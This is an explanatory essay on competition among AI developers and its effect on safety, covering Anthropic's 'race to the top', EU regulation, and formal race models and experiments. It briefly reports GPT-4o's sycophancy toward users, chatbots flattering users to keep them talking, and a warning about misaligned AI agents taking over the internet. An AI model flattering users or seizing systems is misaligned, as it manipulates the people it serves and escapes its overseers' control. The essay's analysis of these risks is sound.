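Some people accept that there is a race to build AI and think that competing to set ethics standards could make AI safer. Anthropic hopes to start a race to the top among developers. The European Union hopes that strict rules will help its companies sell AI and will spread to other countries.

Even people who worry about competition accept part of this argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns about competitive pressure but adds that it doesn't always reduce safety, because legal liability and the benefits of reliable products can change the outcome.

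### How a careful company could influence its rivals

In October 2023 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, called for "a race to the top on safer AI, more ethical AI", according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*. Anthropic had just published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Kaplan hoped competitors would adopt similar policies. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had always tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

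Customers could put the most direct pressure on rivals. Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that many of Anthropic's early customers were businesses that didn't want a model to make up facts or behave unpredictably. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, says nobody asks for a less safe product. In *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she compares the company's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash tests. A video of a dummy flying through a car window looks bad, but it may help sell the car if buyers learn that the company then fixed the problem.

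Car buyers can also look up crash tests by outside organisations that put many models through the same test, but AI developers mostly choose their own tests and report their own results. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Consumers sometimes reward a company for its principles. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. But that dispute was visible to anyone who follows the news, while few people will ever notice whether a chatbot has a good filter against questions about biological weapons.

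A careful company may also find it easier to recruit. Askell and colleagues observe that employees at technology companies have shown they care a great deal about the social effects of what they build. For example, according to Fortune, Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. OpenAI lost senior researchers to a new competitor, which gives it a reason to keep its remaining safety staff happy. But when cautious people leave a company, the people who stay may be less cautious.

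A company can also influence rivals by showing them that a safeguard is affordable. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for models that might help people with modest resources to make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had done this "at reasonable costs", which makes it harder for a rival to say that such protections would ruin its business. Sharing research also makes safety work easier to copy. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had published all its work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside models to find out why they do what they do.

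Lawmakers can then turn a voluntary practice into a requirement. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Anthropic supported the bill and had proposed an early version of its exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The company says that its framework and similar ones helped inform early AI policy, and it cites SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice as examples of governments starting to require such documents. This may be the most powerful way to influence rivals, because they have to comply with a law even if they would ignore a good example.

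It is also slow. Anthropic admits that government action hasn't kept up with AI, and that talk of safety has gained little traction in the federal government so far. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

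### Europe's bet on trustworthy AI

The European Commission said in 2019 that its ethical approach to AI "aims at building a competitive advantage for European AI companies". The idea is that people won't use AI they don't trust, so companies that have to earn trust at home will find it easier to sell abroad.

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'* (2021) that the race to build AI is setting off a race to regulate it. Good rules can protect people, and they can also help a country compete by making customers more willing to use AI and giving companies legal certainty.

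Strict rules can spread because companies want to sell in a large market. Suppose country A sets new requirements for AI. Its own companies have to meet them, and so do companies from country B that sell in A. These exporters now have costs that competitors selling only in B don't have, so they ask B's government to impose the same requirements on everyone. B ends up with rules that A wrote, and A's companies have already paid to adapt to them. People often call this the Brussels effect, the title of a 2020 book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford.

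Smuha gives the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Various countries outside the EU adopted similar laws, partly so that their companies could serve Europe's 500 million consumers. But AI rules may not spread as easily. An exporter that can sell one version of its software in Europe and another elsewhere doesn't need to lobby its own government for similar rules, and companies that sell only in their home country will lobby against the new costs.

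The GDPR is good evidence that other countries copy European rules, but not that European companies benefit. Critics of the law say it made Europe fall further behind the United States and China in AI. The leading American developers can afford lawyers to help them comply with European rules. The strategy could therefore protect people in Europe and elsewhere without giving European companies the advantage the Commission promised.

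It is also unclear how much customers will pay for ethical AI. Smuha cites a study by the Capgemini Research Institute that found consumers were more loyal to companies with ethical AI and willing to spend more with them. She also cites Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, who wrote that consumers don't want to buy an "ethical" smart toaster. People may say in a survey that they would pay more for ethical AI but still buy the cheaper product.

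### Smuha's reservations

The theory that governments can compete to find the best rules comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns attracting residents with different local policies. If people can easily move to the town that suits them, local governments learn which policies work. Smuha lists what this would require for AI. Governments must be free to set their own rules and able to change them quickly. Everyone must be able to see how well each country's rules work, and companies and workers must be able to move cheaply. One country's rules, or lack of them, must not harm other countries much.

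Smuha thinks it "doubtful" that these conditions hold. States are free to set their own rules, but understanding how different countries regulate AI takes a team of specialised lawyers. Lawmaking is slow, especially in the EU, where 27 countries have to cooperate. Moving a company is expensive because of the factories or energy infrastructure it needs. And a country has little reason to restrict AI that does damage abroad, such as tools for cyberattacks or meddling in foreign elections.

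Smuha nevertheless saw grounds for "cautious optimism" in 2021. Countries hadn't started a ruthless race to the bottom, and many were agreeing on broad principles. In 2019 the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, endorsed a set of ethics principles for AI. But countries with different values may agree only on protections weak enough for all of them to accept. And if every country adopts the same rule and it turns out to be a mistake, none will be trying an alternative. Smuha therefore prefers a mixture of cooperation and competition, with common rules where harm crosses borders and different approaches elsewhere.

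Smuha also pointed out that most of the standards were voluntary guidelines, which nobody could enforce after someone had been harmed. In November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, she wrote on Verfassungsblog that the stakes had changed significantly since that early stage. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Smuha had warned in the earlier paper that agreement on standards depends on political stability, and this was true even within one country.

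### When competition rewards safety

A race to the top needs buyers who can tell which product is safer. It also needs safety practices that rivals can copy without much expense or delay. A company won't adopt a safeguard if it would lose more by releasing late than it would gain by being trusted.

These conditions largely held when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in spring 2025 and the model began to flatter users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged it had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (picture caption in Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Users could see the problem and complain or switch to a rival. OpenAI could undo much of the damage by going back to the earlier version, without delaying its next model. It promised fixes within days, and no regulator had to intervene.

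Even here, competition only partly worked. Steven Adler, the researcher in Nolan's headline, tested ChatGPT in May and found that its behaviour was still "extremely weird". Competition may also have helped to cause the problem. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers it a major reason why an AI would say whatever keeps a user talking. Users who would leave a chatbot that flatters them clumsily may stay with one that does it well.

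The conditions don't hold for a rare catastrophe that mostly harms people who aren't customers. Askell and colleagues give a small example. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault. The fault could have hurt not only the buyers but also pedestrians and other drivers, who can't protect themselves by choosing which cars other people buy.

With AI the damage could be far greater. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $500 billion, and that a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would prevent it. The safeguard would save society an average of $5 billion a year, five times what it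 costs. But the company can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so going without the safeguard loses it an average of only $500 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs.

Customers probably won't notice that a company lacks the safeguard. After five years, the company has about a 95% chance of never having had the accident. If it has avoided the accident, it will look as safe as a rival that spent $5 billion on protection, and it can charge less.

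A disaster would also hurt the company's reputation, and probably every other AI company's. A respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Each company therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful, but it still bears the full cost of its own safeguards and gets only part of the benefit. One suggestion in the survey for dealing with this is that developers could jointly own an insurer and use it to police one another.

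Some safeguards are too expensive or too slow for one company to adopt alone. It is "currently not possible" to protect a model from top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, according to a RAND report cited by Anthropic. In its 2026 framework, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

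In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (April 2025), Adler agrees that competition can make companies safer, but argues that this doesn't ensure that everyone acts safely. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 10%. If four of the developers cut their risk to 0.5%, the total falls to about 4%, but half of that comes from the one developer that didn't change. Adler concludes that competition at the top has to be combined with a minimum standard for everyone.

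Other industries have such minimum standards. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by selling a product sooner, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make it costly to sell an unsafe drug.

### Competing to look ethical

Companies may compete to look ethical instead of behaving ethically. When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, his host said a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". Amodei replied that the company had worked on interpretability for four years while that work had no commercial value. It had also delayed its first Claude model by about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race.

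Both decisions cost Anthropic money, so they are good evidence that it was sincere but poor evidence that the market rewards safety. Amodei says that interpretability had no commercial value in those years, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences" because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime.

A company doesn't have to be sincere for the race to the top to work. If it installs a good safeguard only to impress buyers, people are still safer. But someone has to be able to check that the safeguard works, because otherwise it is cheaper for the company to buy an advertisement than to build one that does.

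*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes how Pan Am spent the 1980s reassuring passengers about its security amid hijacking and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert says the bombing finally convinced the industry to stop using the word "safe" in its advertising.

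Gioino thinks Amodei's warnings reassure engineers and business customers but make the public distrust AI in general. One Anthropic television advertisement showed a burning house and rows of tombstones, and Altman at first took it for satire. If Gioino is right, competing openly on safety may win fewer customers than Anthropic hopes. However, the law requires airlines to give safety briefings whether or not they help to sell tickets.

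### Choosing the weakest standard

If many standards compete, companies may choose the weakest. Lancieri writes in *AI regulation* that countries and companies can use regulation to protect their own interests in the international competition over how to regulate AI. For example, countries might loosen their rules to attract developers, as Askell and colleagues feared.

Smuha's doubts about how easily companies can move are a partial reply. If relocating is expensive, fewer companies will do it to escape a strict law. Moving also doesn't help if the law applies to everything sold in a market, since a developer that wants European customers then has to follow European rules wherever its offices are.

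The reply doesn't work for safety frameworks because developers can weaken them without relocating. Companies can also copy a bad example as easily as a good one. When Anthropic revised its framework in 2026, GovAI hoped other companies would copy Anthropic's new risk reports but worried they would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Adding another competitor

Critics also say that safety-minded companies speed up the race. Amodei helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, where he and some of his future Anthropic co-founders were among the first to recognise that models get better at all kinds of tasks when developers use more data and computing power. Anthropic now develops its own models this way. Another strong competitor gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their models sooner, and it bids for the same chips and researchers.

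Anthropic's defenders can reply that others would have built these models anyway, and that a careful company has to be near the front to have any influence. Few customers will leave an excellent product for a safe but mediocre one, and a safeguard that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. But this means a company can't lead a race to the top without also taking part in the race to build AI.

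The reply was more convincing when Anthropic was a small company trying to catch up. It is now one of the two leaders, so its rivals have to match its new models as well as its safety practices. Nobody can know how fast AI would have developed without Anthropic, or whether its good example has made up for any time everyone else lost because of it. Amodei no longer thinks investing in safety is enough, and now wants developers to slow down together.

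## Why a race could lower safety, in formal models

Suppose that two AI labs compete for a prize worth 100. If they work equally fast, each can expect 50. If one of them skips safety work to go faster, it can expect 80 and its careful rival 20. But each fast lab also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost each lab an amount L. With L at 100, the labs can expect these payoffs:

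| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | 50 each | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| Lab A is fast | A gets 70, B gets 10 | 30 each |

Whatever lab B does, lab A gets 20 more by going fast. The same is true of B, so both go fast and get 30 each, though they would get 50 each if both were careful.

A catastrophe would cause each lab a loss of L, but a lab that speeds up gains 30 from the prize and adds only a tenth of L to its expected losses. Being careful is therefore better for the lab only if L is above 300, or three times the whole prize.

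Lab A hurries partly because it ignores lab B's loss, which is a hazard externality. If A counted both losses, it would choose care whenever L was above 150. The other cause is the contest for the prize. Everything A gains by speeding up comes out of B's share, so together they gain nothing. If they split the prize evenly regardless of speed, neither would have a reason to hurry. The table leaves out the public's losses.

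### How careful a winner can afford to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much caution teams choose when any number of them compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

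A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

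With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the winner's safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. Raising μ, which makes skill matter more in deciding who wins, also makes the race safer because a team then gains little by cutting precautions.

The race also gets more dangerous when the teams know more. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability, and about 42% if both know everything. A team has to take risks to win if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows its rival is close.

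When capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. This supports the argument that a bigger lead allows more caution, but such leads are hard to rely on because the average lead is a third of μ with two teams and only a sixth with five.

There are exceptions. If enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

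### What makes other industries more careful

The teams in Armstrong and his co-authors' model have no customers, courts or regulators, so safety only slows them down. Drug companies face all three. Askell and colleagues add that pressure from customers depends on the company knowing how safe its product is and expecting to be in business long enough to need a good reputation. In the two-lab example with L at 100, speed is worth only 20, so the race would end if a fine, damages or lost customers cost a fast lab more than 20.

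Askell and colleagues expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI. A company may honestly misjudge its own system because neural networks are hard to interpret, and a regulator who can't measure the danger may be too strict or too lenient. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too spread out for a court to blame on one company, and future generations can't sue over harms that affect them.

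A sudden leap in capabilities would make the problem worse. Askell and colleagues imagine a company that suddenly gets more than a decade ahead in tools for cyberattack and defence. It could profit from its lead before customers had time to react, and a court might not be able to enforce a judgment against it. They conclude that if AI advances in such leaps, checks before release would do more good than penalties afterwards.

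They also ask when companies can solve the problem by cooperating. Let p be the chance, in one company's eyes, that its rival will be careful. Being careful is then the better choice if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is the company's payoff if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it is fast, and d if both are fast. Cooperation becomes more likely if companies trust each other more, which raises p. It also becomes more likely if they gain more from joint care, lose less when a rival lets them down, gain less by letting a rival down, or lose more when everyone races.

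These changes don't always work on their own. In the two-lab example, a is 50, b is 10, c is 70 and d is 30, so the payoff from speed is 20 higher whatever p is. Even complete trust wouldn't help, because a lab that was certain its rival would be careful would still do better by choosing speed.

### When regulation helps and when it hurts

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that a race needs regulation only under some conditions. In its model, a developer that ignores safety works s times as fast as a careful one but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The simulated population has 100 developers, which tend to copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best choice. Some are always safe, some always unsafe, and some start out safe and then do whatever their rival did last.

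Suppose that the final prize is near and worth far more than the profits along the way. If all developers ignore safety, they reach the prize s times as fast, but each may lose it to a setback. When the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, they would all be better off taking safety precautions. This threshold is about 33% if ignoring safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast.

But safe behaviour spreads only when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% in the same example. The 3 comes from how the prize is shared. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against another unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across the two kinds of rival, the unsafe developer collects three times as much, so only a high risk of setbacks deters others from copying it.

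Regulation is therefore useful when the risk is between 33% and 78%, because the developers would all be better off acting safely but tend to become unsafe. Above 78%, they act safely without regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that regulation does harm by slowing down work that is worth the risk.

In a long race, the profits along the way matter more than the final prize, and caution spreads more easily. With a 60% chance of a setback, unsafe developers dominate a short race, but safe ones take over in a long one. If the chance of a setback is low, developers in a long race may be too cautious, and encouraging them to take risks would make them better off.

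"Better off" here means the developers' average payoff is higher. Han and colleagues get similar results when a setback also hurts the other developers, but the average still leaves out harm to people outside the race, such as lost jobs or deaths. Counting these losses would make regulation worthwhile at lower levels of risk. A regulator would also need to know roughly how likely a setback is and how much speed a developer gains by ignoring safety, and both are in dispute for frontier AI.

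### Why three labs might go far too fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much a race speeds up AI development. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and making them safer. Safety always gets 5%, so a lab mainly decides how much of the rest to use for capability research.

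At any moment, the danger per month is

(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using a model of a given capability. The second term, k times the speed of progress, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab knows more about safety by the time it reaches the most dangerous models, but it spends more months at each level of danger.

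If the danger over the whole period adds up to H, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a danger of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a chance of about 11%.

A catastrophe at any lab would ruin them all. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, which the first lab to finish is more likely, but not certain, to win. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Against two otherwise equal rivals, that raises its chance of winning from about 33% to 55%.

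Gan then asks how much danger another month of delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it. If a common rule slowed all the labs together, the answer would be 0.25 percentage points of H, which simply reflects that they prefer to have their money sooner. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it needs the delay to remove three times as much, or 0.75 points. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5. In general, with N labs, the figure is

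N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. For three labs it comes to about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much as under the common rule.

The difference this makes is enormous:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
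| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, if speed didn't affect who won the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If every lab also had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 54% in a race and 4% under a common rule.

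The contest and the hazard externality multiply each other, so their shares of the danger are harder to separate. If speed didn't affect who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule achieves. If each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33% with the contest still going on, and ending the contest would then account for only 39% of the same improvement. Gan averages the two shares and attributes about 65% to the contest.

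### What would slow these labs down

In this model, a single careful lab reduces the risk only a little. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the 0.06% that the common rule would require, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. A promise by all three to slow down would not last long either, since each would gain by breaking it.

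Complete openness works as well as a common rule. If every lab published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so they would have no reason to rush for the prize. Each lab's research would also make everyone's models more dangerous, including its own, so the lab would bear the full danger it added.

Real labs are unlikely to be so open. Gan acknowledges that a lab would regain a head start if it published late or withheld some research, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. Releasing a finished model's weights also reveals less than publishing the research behind it. The result therefore only weakly supports releasing open-weight models as companies do today.

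Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but set no limit on speed. The accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could still lead labs to do more safety work. If they raised the share of computing power each lab uses for safety to 25%, the danger would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would move all their remaining computing power into capability research in response. The model can't show whether the audits would have this effect.

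### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI. Gan also assumed that racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research, and chose κ, the value of a head start, to produce that result in the model. The model calculates how much a common rule would slow labs racing at this speed. Because that speed was assumed, the model provides no evidence that real labs are racing this fast.

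That part also depends on some strong assumptions. Under the common rule, a lab with 100,000 chips would use only 60 of them for capability research. It still gets through the takeoff period in 69 months because the model assumes that the lab's computing power doubles every six months regardless, growing to almost 3,000 times its initial size by the end. It is hard to see who would pay for all those chips while the lab's AI systems barely improved. The version that allows at most a year's delay is more believable, but it leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

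The method fails under some other starting assumptions. No value of κ makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability research if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Both cases are plausible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates between 5 and 10%. Those estimates are not specific to full-speed development, so the risk in Gan's scenario should be higher.

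The labs still move fast in these cases. With κ held at its original value, they race even harder if the takeoff period is short, because finishing it quickly means fewer months of danger. If the risk is very low, they hurry even without a contest. So the claim that racing is too fast is more robust than the claim that the contest is mainly to blame. When Gan lowers the assumed risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share of the blame drops to 44%.

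### Whether a shared danger can stop a race

The two-lab example assumed that each fast lab adds to the danger. If the danger instead depends only on the most advanced model, one fast lab creates the whole 20-point risk and a second adds nothing. With L at 200, the labs get 50 each if both are careful and 10 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 40 and the careful lab has a net loss of 20.

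A lab now does best by being careful if its rival is careful too, and by racing if its rival races, so its choice depends on trust. It should be careful if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will be. The heads of the leading labs have described their position in much the same way. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement.

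This exchange comes from *Racing to Ruin*, in which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms with this problem. Each can stop developing at any time but can't start again. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, and they go no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to. But both may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop.

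In the altered two-lab example, raising L to 400 doesn't rule out a race either. Two racing labs now lose 30 each, so both would prefer that neither had started, but a lab that turned careful while the other raced would lose 60. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same kind of trap when there are many firms. Firms can expect to gain from reaching AGI when their number is below a critical level, but they race above that level too, even though they expect to lose. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether they take part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

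*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this situation a "suicide region". It rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which both sides hold back because a war would destroy them both. In its model, the prospect of a worse disaster doesn't restrain the firms, but well-designed liability does, because it imposes a cost on the firm that acts unsafely. Sharing the prize also helps because it makes being first less valuable.

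*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its model again has two firms, but each can now speed up, slow down or pause as often as it likes. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger unless a firm's AI gets ahead of it. Both firms then risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

The result depends on how the danger compares with what a firm earns by going faster. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it develops at full speed and shrink at a rate of 1 when its rival does, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5. If the danger is a constant rate below 0.5, they race. A firm whose rival is already racing gains twice as much by racing too, a rate of 1, because its rival's progress hurts it either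 way. So when the danger is between 0.5 and 1, both firms may keep pace with safety, or both may race because each expects the other to. Above 1, racing forever no longer makes sense, even against a rival that would never slow down.

Fear of disaster can restrain these firms for two reasons. The danger comes from the leader, so the leader can reduce it at once by pausing. And both firms earn profits continuously, so the one in second place still makes money. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, the winner takes nearly everything. Which model fits AI better depends on whether being first brings a decisive advantage, the question that divides Dignum from people who believe in the race. A shared interest in avoiding disaster may be enough to slow companies down if AI is an ordinary market with several profitable companies, but probably not if the first to reach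 superintelligence can dominate everyone else.

Even in the hopeful model, high danger doesn't always make firms cautious. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. The firms in the model also know exactly where the safe limit is, which no developer today knows.

### Where the models disagree about remedies

In most of the models, more competitors mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability. The models differ on what a single careful company can achieve. In the University of Chicago's account, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model the rivals also slow down, but not by much. Gan adds that if the prize is small enough compared with the rest of a company's value, rivals respond to a small slowdown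 by speeding up instead. So theory gives some support to Anthropic's hope of influencing others by its example, but whether this would work depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

Better safety research has opposite effects on development speed in two of the models. In Gan's model, labs that learn about safety 25% faster raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, because a delay would now remove less danger. The danger still falls, but by less than if they had not increased capability research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety research makes it easier for firms to hold back, because they can keep their capabilities level with safety and still grow quickly. If safety advances at 90% of full speed instead of half, firms can agree to hold back when the danger is above 0.1, rather than 0.5.

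Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add that limiting computing power can backfire. If there are few firms, giving each more resources makes a catastrophe less likely, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but if there are many, it makes one more likely.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release AI too early or too late. Firms may rush to gain the advantages of being first, especially if their technologies are very similar. They may also wait for a rival to take the risk so that they can learn from its experience. In that case, competition delays AI even when the firms would earn more in total by releasing it sooner.

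The models differ most on transparency. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know more about each other take more risks. Each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use the information only to work out how much caution it can give up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy is the problem because firms can respond to what they learn. A firm that hides its best model until release can race ahead for months before its rival notices, and the longer it can hide, the more tempting this becomes. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a developer's unreleased models. If evaluators promptly reported a sudden acceleration, rivals could respond before the racing firm built a lasting lead.

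That works only if the danger is great enough for the firms to want to hold back. In *Racing to Ruin*, where nobody can restart after stopping, openness can also do harm. If firms only partly trust each other, learning sooner that a rival has stopped may tempt each to keep going until the other stops. Stopping early makes sense again only when firms learn of a rival's stop even faster.

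## What experiments and expert surveys show

The formal models predict how competitors would act in an imagined race, but real people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports one of the few direct tests. The experiment is a two-person game based on a race much like the one in *To regulate or not*, which Han co-wrote.

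### The game

The data cover 338 people, who played online in pairs. Each player represented a company racing a rival for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice. A game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

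Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got half each. In every round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

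These are the points that players could expect on average if they made the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | One Unsafe, one Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 61 each | 109 and 5 |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 49 and 5 |
| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 12 and 5 |

At 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so there is little reason to be careful. At 60%, two careful players do much better than two reckless ones, but a careful player with a reckless rival gets almost nothing, so the best choice depends on whether a player trusts the rival to be careful. At 90%, being reckless in every round helps only if the rival is reckless too, and even then very little.

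Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round game, that one move carried a 10% chance of a setback even at the highest maximum risk. A player therefore had good reason to choose Unsafe once, but not repeatedly.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before they collected data, so they couldn't adjust the predictions to fit the results. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' general willingness to take risks to affect how they played.

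The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk. At the 90% level, this gave a typical winner roughly an even chance of losing everything. To measure willingness to take risks, the researchers had asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The gamble players picked didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

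The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the others. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks. It is therefore unclear whether even a ninefold increase in the maximum risk made players more careful.

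Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. Results found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who checks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

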